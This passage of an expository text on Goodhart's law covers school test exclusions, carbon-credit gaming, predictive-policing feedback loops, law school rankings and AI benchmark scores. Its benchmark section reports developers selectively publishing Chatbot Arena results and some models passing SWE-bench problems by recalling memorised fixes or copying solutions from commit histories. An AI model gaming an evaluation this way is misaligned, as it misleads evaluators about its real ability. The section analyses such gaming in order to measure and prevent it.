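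Figlio and Getzler cite an earlier version of Figlio's work, which reports that low performers received fewer and shorter suspensions in the weeks of cramming before the test. Keeping those pupils in class may help them learn, whereas suspending them on test day only removes their scores.

A state official told Education Week that the incentive had disappeared because Florida had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance since 2002. That change does not remove the incentive entirely, because a school can still raise its average improvement by leaving out a pupil it expects to improve less than the others.

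### What exclusion does to comparisons between schools

Suppose School A tests all 100 of its pupils, and they average 60 points. School B's pupils would average 59 if all 100 took the test, but the school exempts five who would have averaged 20. Its published average is 61, so it ranks above School A even though its pupils know less. When some schools exclude pupils and others don't, a school's average is a less reliable measure of what its pupils have learned. For a parent or official who selects schools by their scores, this is a negative change in the covariance in the three-part split.

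A density ratio shows only a small change at School B. Leaving out five pupils makes each of the others 1.05 times as common in the test results, so χ² is only 0.05. A bound based on that ratio can be correct for the 95 pupils who took the test, but any harm from a needless transfer to special education falls on the other five.

The old test results would show how much a school could raise its average by exempting its weakest pupils, but not how many schools would do it. They also wouldn't show how pupils would fare after a school transferred them to raise its average.

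If the state had earlier scores for School B's exempt pupils, it could estimate their missing results and bring the school's published average back near 59. In the two Florida counties with such data, 94% of pupils had scores from a different standardized test. The estimates would be less reliable for young children with no previous results, and they wouldn't undo the effects of an unnecessary transfer.

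Another remedy is to count everybody. The US No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required schools to include pupils with disabilities and to meet targets for them as a separate group. Figlio and Getzler expected this to create new incentives to label pupils as disabled. The label can bring extra time in the test, which could help a weak pupil who has no clear disability. A school might also label strong pupils with mild dyslexia to help the disability group reach its target.

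### Evidence of real learning

Rising scores could reflect both exclusion and better teaching. To separate them, researchers can look at outcomes that schools have no reason to manipulate, such as pupils' later education and earnings.

Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* presents a study from Texas. Pupils at schools in danger of falling below the minimum standard were later more likely to attend and finish a four-year college, and they earned more at age 25. Accountability produced real improvement here, so the population mean rose.

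Higher-performing schools trying to earn a better rating responded mainly by exempting low scorers. Years later, those students earned less and were less likely to have completed college. The same state system therefore caused improvement in some schools and gaming in others, depending on which rating was within reach. An average over all Texas schools would hide this difference. Pressure to raise the same scores led to lasting gains in some schools, which is evidence against the idea that the test was simply a bad measure of learning.

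### Plants that produced more waste gas

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, companies could earn tradable credits by reducing emissions. Buyers used the credits to cover their own emissions. One way to earn credits was to destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a byproduct of making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

Destroying the waste gas HFC-23 cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. A tonne of HFC-23 earned thousands of credits because it warms the climate so strongly, so a plant could make money by producing extra HFC-23 and destroying it.

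*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) studied HFC-23 projects in the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto scheme for developing countries. The same plants produced significantly less of the gas in periods when they could not claim credits for it.

Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later examined Russian plants in Joint Implementation, the equivalent scheme for countries with their own emissions targets. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that they found a dramatic rise in waste HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, both powerful greenhouse gases, between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

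According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large Russian projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011, and production of the waste gases then rose to unprecedented levels. This compares only a few plants over time, so something else might have changed at the same moment. But growing sales are an unlikely explanation, because according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), at least two of the plants made more waste gas without a corresponding increase in their main product.

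### Why the extra gas lowered the value of every credit

Suppose a plant normally releases waste gas equivalent to 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If it destroys that gas, it earns 100 credits. Buyers can then emit 100 tonnes more, and total emissions stay the same. Now suppose the plant increases its waste gas to 150 tonnes and destroys it all. It earns 150 credits, but it has still avoided only the 100 tonnes it would otherwise have released. Total emissions rise by 50 tonnes once buyers use the credits.

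Each tonne destroyed is a case, and V is the emissions it avoids compared with having no scheme. The average of V falls from 1 to 0.67. The scheme gives every destroyed tonne the same credit, so it doesn't select among them. The predicted gain and the change in covariance are both zero, and the whole loss comes from a shift in the population mean.

Reweighting the old tonnes can't reproduce this, because each had V = 1, and any weighted average of ones is 1. The extra tonnes are chemically identical to the old ones, so measuring the gas more carefully wouldn't help either.

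The useful record here is the plant's output of its main product, a refrigerant. If waste gas rises by half while refrigerant output stays the same, an inspector can see that something is wrong. A scheme can then limit credits to the waste per tonne of refrigerant that was normal before crediting. The plant earns no extra credits by exceeding that ratio, although it may still have a reason to make more refrigerant than it can sell at a profit.

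This safeguard requires a baseline from before companies began to respond to the scheme. Carbon Pulse describes a study by the research institute RFF, which found that some plants in the Clean Development Mechanism increased their HCFC production between 2001 and 2004, the years that set their baselines. If the plant in the example had raised its waste gas to 130 tonnes in those years, a limit based on that period would let it claim credits for 30 unnecessary tonnes every year afterwards.

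The same study found that other plants received too few credits, and that the two errors may have cancelled out across the 19 HFC-23 projects. If so, the average credit from these projects represented about a tonne of avoided emissions, and the harm to the climate was smaller than the behaviour of individual plants suggests. That wouldn't show that the plants didn't respond, and the finding doesn't cover the Russian projects.

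Extra waste gas was only one of the problems with carbon credits. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimate that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits probably did not represent reductions caused by the scheme. They calculate that this may have allowed global emissions to be about 600 million tonnes higher. But if a company would have cut its emissions anyway, the credit didn't change its behaviour, and the error is in the scheme's estimate of what the company would have emitted without the credit. Only the part of the 600 million tonnes that came from companies responding to the credits, as the Russian plants did, counts as causal Goodhart.

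## Cases in which a metric changes behaviour or produces its own data

Report cards, school tests and carbon credits changed which patients, pupils or tonnes of gas were counted. A metric can also mislead when the people, places or institutions it covers stay the same. For example, police forecasts can determine which crimes the police record, and rankings can change how law schools and AI developers behave.

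### Recorded drug crime in Oakland

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. The goal is to match patrols to actual crime, but the software uses recorded crime as a proxy. Police find some crimes only because they are nearby, so a district with more patrols can have more recorded crime without having more crime.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of actual drug use. They built the estimate from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Two largely non-white, low-income districts had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them, while estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

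Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, one of the largest vendors, on these records for every day of 2011. Each recorded crime raises the algorithm's forecast for the same place, and the effect then fades. Police following its forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

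So far there is no feedback, because the algorithm only reproduces a skew already in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac simulated police who find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

The 20% figure is an assumption, and police did not use these forecasts to patrol Oakland. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions. If the drug-use estimate is roughly right, the records are skewed. But the feedback loop follows from the assumption that extra patrols discover extra crime, and the simulation can't show how much more they discover.

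### Patrols that generate their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out where such a loop ends. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour.
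2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A, or λ_B in area B.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Patrols therefore go where recorded crime is high, and only patrols add records. The true crime rates never change.

If the two rates are equal, the officer never learns this. The long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The two Oakland regions with the most past incidents had 609 and 379. Starting with those numbers of red and black balls, the officer would keep spending about 62% of days in the first region even if both had the same amount of crime.

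If the rates differ, the result is more extreme. Let x be the share of red balls. When a new ball enters the urn, the probability that it is red is

xλ_A / [xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B]

This is greater than x whenever λ_A is greater than λ_B, so each new record tends to raise x. Ensign and colleagues prove that x approaches 1. Eventually every patrol goes to the area with more crime, even if the rates are 11% and 10% and the right split would be 52 to 48.

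Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in the busier area, though. At those rates, the number of records in the busier area grows roughly as the other area's number to the power 1.1. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and follows this average path, the busier area gets 90% of patrols only after about 350 billion recorded crimes. The loop is faster when the gap in crime rates is larger. It is also faster when old records expire, as they do in PredPol's algorithm, because new records then aren't outnumbered by a growing total of old ones. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days with crime rates based on Oakland drug use, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing in each round. The urn converged on sending the whole force to one region, although that region had only 57% of the crime in one comparison and 61% in the other.

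### Correcting the records

The remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the system ignores 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. In general, it keeps a crime found in A with probability 1 − x and a crime found in B with probability x. New records then arrive at these rates:

- from A: x · λ_A · (1 − x)
- from B: (1 − x) · λ_B · x

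The factor x(1 − x) is the same for A and B, so records accumulate in proportion to λ_A and λ_B. Ensign and colleagues point out that this correction is a version of a standard survey method, which weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample. A density ratio can correct this feedback because the police know how they allocated their patrols and crime rates stay fixed in the model.

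Police also learn about crimes from public reports. The table shows the long-run share of patrols in the busier area, which I calculated from the urn model's limiting formula. I assumed that public reports match true crime and count the same as crimes that patrols discover.

| Crime rates in the two areas | Correct share | Discoveries only | Discoveries and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
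| 3.69 and 2.82 a day | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| 3.69 and 2.36 a day | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Reports remove most, but not all, of the distortion. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol's algorithm itself, running each set-up 300 times over a simulated year. Its patrol shares fluctuated around the right level with the correction, but without it they varied widely between runs and did not settle at that level.

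The correction generously assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, that residents report it at the true rate, and that patrols don't deter anyone. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if discovered and reported crime don't reflect actual crime.

### Crimes that the public reports

Some of PredPol's developers object that the loop depends on a kind of data that most place-based systems don't use. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) say that most of these systems forecast crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report, so any loop would lead police to places where residents call for help. Brantingham and Mohler helped write the 2015 paper that presented the algorithm.

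A randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police also provided field data between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas, without knowing whether the algorithm or a police analyst had chosen them. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. Inside the target areas, arrests roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

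This is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to the algorithm's did not immediately change who was arrested, but weaker evidence about feedback. The two kinds of map alternated at random within the same divisions, so records from one day could influence both kinds on later days, and both could share a bias that built up over months. The analysts' maps may also have had their own feedback loop. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or forecasts crimes that police have more discretion over.

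Reported crime may even produce the opposite loop, in which patrols prevent burglaries, fewer reports come from the places police visit, and later forecasts shift patrols elsewhere. In the trial, crime fell by 7.4% at the average level of patrolling on the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% on the analysts' maps, though the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference between the two.

In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Kristian Lum answers that the Oakland data already included incidents without an arrest, and that reports are biased too, because some communities report more of their crime than others. That is a fair objection to using reports to measure crime. But a neighbourhood's habit of calling the police less often skews the forecasts without necessarily making them worse each year, because feedback requires patrols to change what residents report.

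### Law school rankings

*U.S. News & World Report* ranks every accredited American law school on a single list. The goal is good legal education, and the proxy is a score that includes entering students' test results and graduates' success in finding jobs.

*Rating the Rankings*, by the sociologists Espeland and Sauder (2009), describes how a new ranking can bring a school champagne and bonuses or emergency meetings and fear of dismissal. Most educators criticize how publishers compile the rankings, but they can't ignore them, because a school's rank affects applications, alumni and employers. The rankings can therefore turn a meaningless difference into a real one. If one of two equally good schools ranks higher by chance, that school may attract stronger applicants the following year and then deserve its higher rank.

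Espeland and Sauder interviewed 137 law school administrators and faculty members. According to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, they found that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank and that many spent heavily to do so, in a kind of "arms race". Much of this spending must cancel out, since one school can rise only if another falls. A scholarship that draws a high-scoring student away from a rival improves one school's figures and worsens the other's, but adds no high-scoring students to the profession.

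A school can change its admissions without spending more. If it gives test scores more weight, it has to give other qualities less weight. *Rankings and Diversity* discusses faculty members' concerns about how rankings affect law schools' diversity.

Schools can also change only the figures they report. A graduate working in a beauty salon once counted as much toward a school's employment figures as one working in a law firm. *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules, according to GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), but Sauder called the process "a continual game" in which schools find new ways around each improvement.

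The evidence comes from real schools, and interviews can reveal motives that admissions statistics would not. But the interviews can't show how much the rankings changed legal education, because every accredited school is ranked and there is no unranked group to compare. Staff who resent the rankings may also blame them for decisions they would have made anyway.

### What a higher AI benchmark score can mean

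An AI benchmark measures a population of models, and developers build each new model knowing which benchmarks others will judge it by. The goal is a model useful for real work, and the proxy is its score. A score can be misleading for several reasons, only some of which arise in response to the benchmark.

| What affects the score | What is different | Is it feedback from the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
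| Real improvement | The model does the underlying work better | Yes, if the benchmark guided the work |
| Training towards the test | The model does better on similar questions | Yes |
| Selective submission | The developer publishes the best of several scores | Yes |
| Contamination | The model saw test problems or answers in training | Only if the benchmark's use put them there |
| Test error | The test marks right answers wrong, or wrong ones right | No |

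### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then converts the votes into scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models and began the study after seeing how the Arena treated them.

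This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Because voting is noisy, the highest score will probably be too high even if all the versions are equally good. The size of this error is disputed. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

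For normally distributed scores, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 averages 1.87 and the best of 50 averages 2.25. The three claims therefore imply standard deviations of about 65, 27 and 5 points. The lowest is close to what voting noise alone would produce. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, 3,000 votes between evenly matched models leave a standard error of about 6 points.

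Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replies that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only noise. But a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. New votes gradually remove an advantage that came from noise, but not one that comes from a version suiting Arena voters better. LMArena regards finding such a version as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers identify their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well Arena votes represent what other users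 need.

The programmer Simon Willison criticized LMArena's first reply for skipping what he considered the most interesting point, that letting companies discard low scores encourages them to game the ranking. Discarding scores also hides how the companies' other versions performed. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows, but Singh and colleagues saw no private entries from academic labs.

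### Training on the leaderboard's questions

Developers can also train on the prompts they receive from Arena users. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because some are repeated, and in the study's sample, 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

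To test how useful Arena data is for training, researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. Another language model compared the answers to these prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MMLU is a general multiple-choice test.

| Share of training data from the Arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
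|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the result doesn't establish that the gain would be the same on the Arena. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate 98.6% with Arena rankings. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data, which is the problem the paper examines.

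The experiment shows that training a model towards one kind of question can more than double its win rate without improving its score on MMLU, a broader test. But MMLU tests different skills, and a model that answers Arena questions better may well be more useful to people who ask similar ones. The experiment doesn't show how much Arena data any company used for training.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

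SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real software problems. It contains 500 problems from public code repositories, and a solution counts as correct if the repaired program passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported two faults that push scores in opposite directions.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems:

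- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded particular implementation details, such as a function name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task had not requested.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These faults lower scores, and they would exist even if nobody had competed on the benchmark. The 59.4% figure also doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of all 500, still more than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as its earlier estimate. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

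Contamination raises scores. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, and each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task for some problems. Contamination can also let a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

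Contamination can occur without Goodhart's law. SWE-bench's fixes were public before the benchmark existed, and developers commonly train on public code, so a model could have learned them even if its developer had never heard of SWE-bench. The leak counts as feedback to the extent that the benchmark's popularity spread the answers further or led developers to train on them. OpenAI's audit shows that models had been trained on the material, but not why it was in their training data.

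### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, and the Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track progress with it. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited the replacement. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws its recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

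If the smaller count is right, 531 problems are sound, but a pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 56 passes were on broken problems. Some tests were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass, and a model may guess an unstated requirement, so these passes needn't involve cheating. Much of the rise to 80.3% may be real improvement, but not all of it can be read that way.

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A commit history is a project's record of past changes, which can include the human-written fix. Unlike contamination, this copying happens during the test, so evaluators can prevent it by controlling what the model can access.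 In its runs of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history after the original problem and blocks internet access.

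## Estimating the feedback and the guarantees that survive it

Researchers could measure the response to report cards, school tests and carbon credits because institutions had already used them for years. A lender who has not yet announced a score needs to know D(θ) in advance, but can't in general infer it from records that predate the announcement.

Suppose two towns have identical applicants, with the scores and repayment rates of the loan example. In the first town, nobody knows how to forge a score. In the second, the 40% of applicants who have bad scores and would default all know a forger, but so far have had no reason to pay one. Once the lender requires a good score, accepted borrowers repay at a rate of 0.80 in the first town and 0.44 in the second. The lender's records from before the requirement are the same in both towns, so collecting more of them wouldn't help the lender tell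 which town it is in. It has to either run an experiment or make an assumption about how applicants will respond.

### Why data from one rule aren't enough

Deploying a rule reveals the population under that rule, but not necessarily under any other. In the biased-coin example, the success rate is 1/2 + μX + εθX. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the rule θ = 0.2 produces success rates of 72% for X = +1 and 28% for X = −1. If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.6, it produces the same rates. Returning to θ = 0 would give 70% and 30% in the first case but 60% and 40% in the second.

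Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study this problem for predictions that change outcomes but not features. They want to estimate

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

M is the average outcome for people with features x if the institution gives them the prediction ŷ. Anyone who knows M can work out the effect of a new model before deploying it by inserting the new model's predictions. But most models give the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so the data contain only one value of ŷ for each x. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that recovering M is then impossible without further assumptions.

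The remedy is to find people who are alike but received different treatment.

| Source of variation | Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | People who receive different rules or predictions by chance | One person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome |
| Staggered deployment | Regions that adopt the rule earlier and later | The regions would otherwise have changed in the same way |
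| A threshold | People just above and just below a cut-off | People near the cut-off are otherwise alike |
| The shape of the model | Outcomes where the prediction curves and the features' own effect doesn't | The features' own effect is simpler than the model, and the two effects add up |

Random assignment needs the weakest assumptions, but measuring a weak response takes many people. Suppose the institution applies θ = 0 to a random half of the group with X = +1 and θ = 0.2 to the other half. If ε = 0.6, the success rates differ by 12 percentage points, and that difference reaches three standard errors with fewer than 300 people in each half. If ε = 0.1, the rates differ by only 2 points, and reaching three standard errors takes more than 9,000 people in each half.

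Random variation in predictions also supports conclusions only about predictions that similar people had some chance of receiving. This is the absolute-continuity condition from the density-ratio theorems, applied to predictions. Some systems already produce this variation because they add random noise to their predictions to protect privacy. A lender would have to set interest rates partly at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is currently an obstacle to this.

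The study of hospital report cards used staggered deployment when it compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states. Such a comparison is biased if states adopt a metric because their problems are already getting worse.

A threshold can replace random assignment. If a bank charges a higher interest rate to everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20%, a jump in defaults at exactly 20% suggests that the higher rate causes some of them. The jump shows the effect only for people near the threshold, unless one assumes the effect is the same for everyone. Applicants who know the threshold may also game their scores to land just below it, which can ruin the comparison because the people on either side are no longer alike.

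The shape of the model can help estimate the feedback even without randomness or a threshold. Suppose the direct effect of a feature x on the outcome is linear, and the deployed prediction is x² + x. Any curvature in the outcomes must then come from the prediction, so if the outcomes contain a 0.3x² term, each unit of prediction adds 0.3 to the outcome. But if the direct effect of x is also curved, that curvature would be wrongly attributed to the prediction.

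Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US census records of income, with simulated responses. They trained a second model that took each person's original prediction as an extra input. When the original predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, this second model did worse under a new rule than one that ignored predictions. When the original predictions contained even a little noise, included nonlinear terms or were rounded, it did about as well as a model trained under the new rule. This approach requires institutions to record the prediction each person received, and benchmark datasets rarely include it.

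### When a small trial misleads

A trial can be perfectly random and still give the wrong answer if people affect each other. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write the problem as

E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(Ŷᵢ = f_new(x))]

The institution applies the new model to everyone on the left, but changes only person i's prediction on the right. Economists and statisticians call the difference interference.

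In the loan example, suppose people learn to game the score partly from each other, so that the gaming share is g = 0.1 + 0.4s, where s is the share of applicants the lender judges by the score. In a trial on 1% of applicants, g is 0.104 and accepted borrowers repay at a rate of 0.74. When the lender applies the score to everyone, g rises to 0.5 and the rate falls to 0.57. The trial measured the repayment rate correctly for its own participants, but they had very few people to learn gaming from.

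Interference can also make a trial exaggerate an effect. For example, a navigation app that tests a quiet road on one driver in a hundred can overestimate the time it would save by sending everyone there.

One solution is to randomize whole towns or markets, so that people who influence each other face the same rule. That leaves far fewer units to compare, and it still fails if forgers advertise in the next town. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that data from a full deployment can capture some of this influence, since connected people tend to have similar features and so get similar predictions. A model built from experiments on individuals, such as the Kenyan experiment that paid people to change their phone use, would not capture this influence.

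### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much a firm can change the people who use its service. Let U be the set of users, F the set of actions open to the firm, z(u) a user's present data and z_f(u) the same user's data if the firm takes action f. The firm's performative power is

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

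It is the largest average change in users' data that any available action can cause. An investigator chooses what to record and how to measure distance. For a video platform, z might be the hours a viewer spends on a certain kind of video.

When a firm's power P is low, ignoring feedback can raise its risk only slightly. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, training on existing data gives a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, which is 0.04 when L = 1 and P = 0.01. As with stability and optimality, this guarantee covers the firm's loss and not what happens to its users.

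Competition reduces power in this sense. In one model that Hardt and colleagues analyse, two firms that offer equally good services each have zero power in equilibrium, because users would leave a firm that demanded more of them. But many weak firms can still move a population if they act alike. A small lender that changes its credit score has little effect on how people manage their money, but if every lender relies on the same score, applicants have as much reason to game it as they would under a monopoly.

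Because P is defined by the most powerful action, testing any single action gives a lower bound on it. A regulator can use that bound to show that a firm has power. Guaranteeing that feedback is harmless requires an upper bound, which means either testing every action or making an assumption about the untested ones.

### An experiment on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging its results. Their Chrome extension reordered or hid parts of Google and Bing pages before the user saw them, adding a delay of about 40 milliseconds. It chose an arrangement at random for each search and kept it if the user repeated the search. The researchers therefore needed no access to either company's algorithm.

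Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks. The analysis used the 45,625 that remained after dropping each participant's first four days and the pages that the extension couldn't read reliably. Almost 99% were on Google. The table shows how many clicks the top ordinary result lost.

| Change to the Google results page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
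| Swap it with the second result | 44% |
| Swap it with the third result | 63% |
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add ads and a shopping box | 44% |
| Swap it with the second result and add a shopping box | 53% |
| Swap it with the second result and add ads and a shopping box | 66% |

The first swap reduced the result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%. On Bing, the same swap reduced the result's clicks by 53%, though this estimate is much less precise. The last four rows cover only the 3.2% of searches for which Google normally showed a shopping box.

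The experiment is relevant to a European Commission case in which Google had demoted rival shopping-comparison sites and promoted its own. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt use their figures to sketch the possible effect on such a rival. If the rival gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of those while it ranks first or second, and loses about 53% of the clicks in those positions when demoted, Google can redirect roughly 30% of its referral traffic. The 80% is close to a figure from the case, but the 70% is an assumption.

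In the experiment, whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine used clicks to measure relevance, they would therefore seem to support almost any ranking it used. Clicks still carried some information about relevance, because Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the original second or third result did when the extension moved either one there.

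These are strong measurements of an immediate response, but they don't cover slower ones, such as website owners redesigning their pages to rank higher or users losing trust in the top result. The researchers had contacted the participants personally or by email. The analysis also assumes that a rearranged page doesn't change how someone behaves in later searches, and Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt kept the changes small partly for that reason. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because users noticed that the results had got worse.

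### Detecting feedback in a stream of data

An institution that hasn't run an experiment may notice only that its data are changing. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish changes that a model causes from those that would have happened anyway. A hospital's patients may get older whatever model it uses, but a triage system can change when patients arrive. A model that predicts readmissions may seem to get worse because doctors give extra care to the patients it flags and fewer of them return.

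Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm in all of these situations. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method intended to isolate the changes a model causes.

1. Divide the range of one feature into bands, and label the cases in alternate bands 1 and 0, whatever the model would have predicted.
2. After a fixed number of cases, swap the labels, and keep swapping them at the same interval.
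3. Within each interval, measure whether cases that received a correct label became more or less common, and do the same for cases that received a wrong one.
4. Test whether the two sets of changes differ.

An outside trend is unlikely to reverse every time the labels do, so a consistent difference suggests that the labels are causing it.

In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the method nearly always found strong feedback but often missed weak feedback. For predictions that made similar cases rarer, detection rose from 4% at the weakest level of feedback to 50% at ten times that strength and 100% at a hundred times. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20% across the experiments. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but 20% is far more than their 1% significance level should produce.

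ADWIN, a standard detector that monitors the features, did better than the new method when a simple classifier caused the feedback, although ADWIN can't identify the cause of a change. DDM, which monitors the error rate, never detected the feedback. The simulated feedback made cases easier to classify, so errors fell, much as the radiotherapy model's accuracy rose while more patients died.

The method works badly once the population has settled. When the simple classifier handled a quarter of the cases, detection dropped noticeably because the population soon reached a stable state. An institution that first checks for drift after years of using a rule may therefore find none, even if the rule changed the population a great deal at the beginning.

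Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset with known feedback, so they added simulated feedback to three existing ones. Their method detected the feedback almost perfectly in data on loans and drinking water, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed completely in data on credit cards, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. The method also requires an institution to misclassify some people on purpose, which few hospitals or courts could justify.

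### How much of the predicted gain survives

Suppose the lender somehow has a limit on how much the population will change. The following bound combines that limit with a limit on selection. The bound is elementary algebra, not a theorem from the papers on either subject.

Let V lie between 0 and 1. Let w be the weight the rule gives each kind of case, scaled to average 1 over P₀ and never above k. The goal rate the lender predicts from old data is a = E₀[wV]. Let δ be the total variation distance between P₀ and D(θ), which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of cases. If a tenth of people change, δ is at most 0.1.

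When the lender applies the same weights to the new population, the goal rate among selected cases is

E_D[wV] / E_D[w]

Both wV and w lie between 0 and k, so the change in population can alter each average by at most kδ. The numerator is therefore at least a − kδ and the denominator at most 1 + kδ. If a ≥ kδ,

goal rate ≥ (a − kδ) / (1 + kδ)

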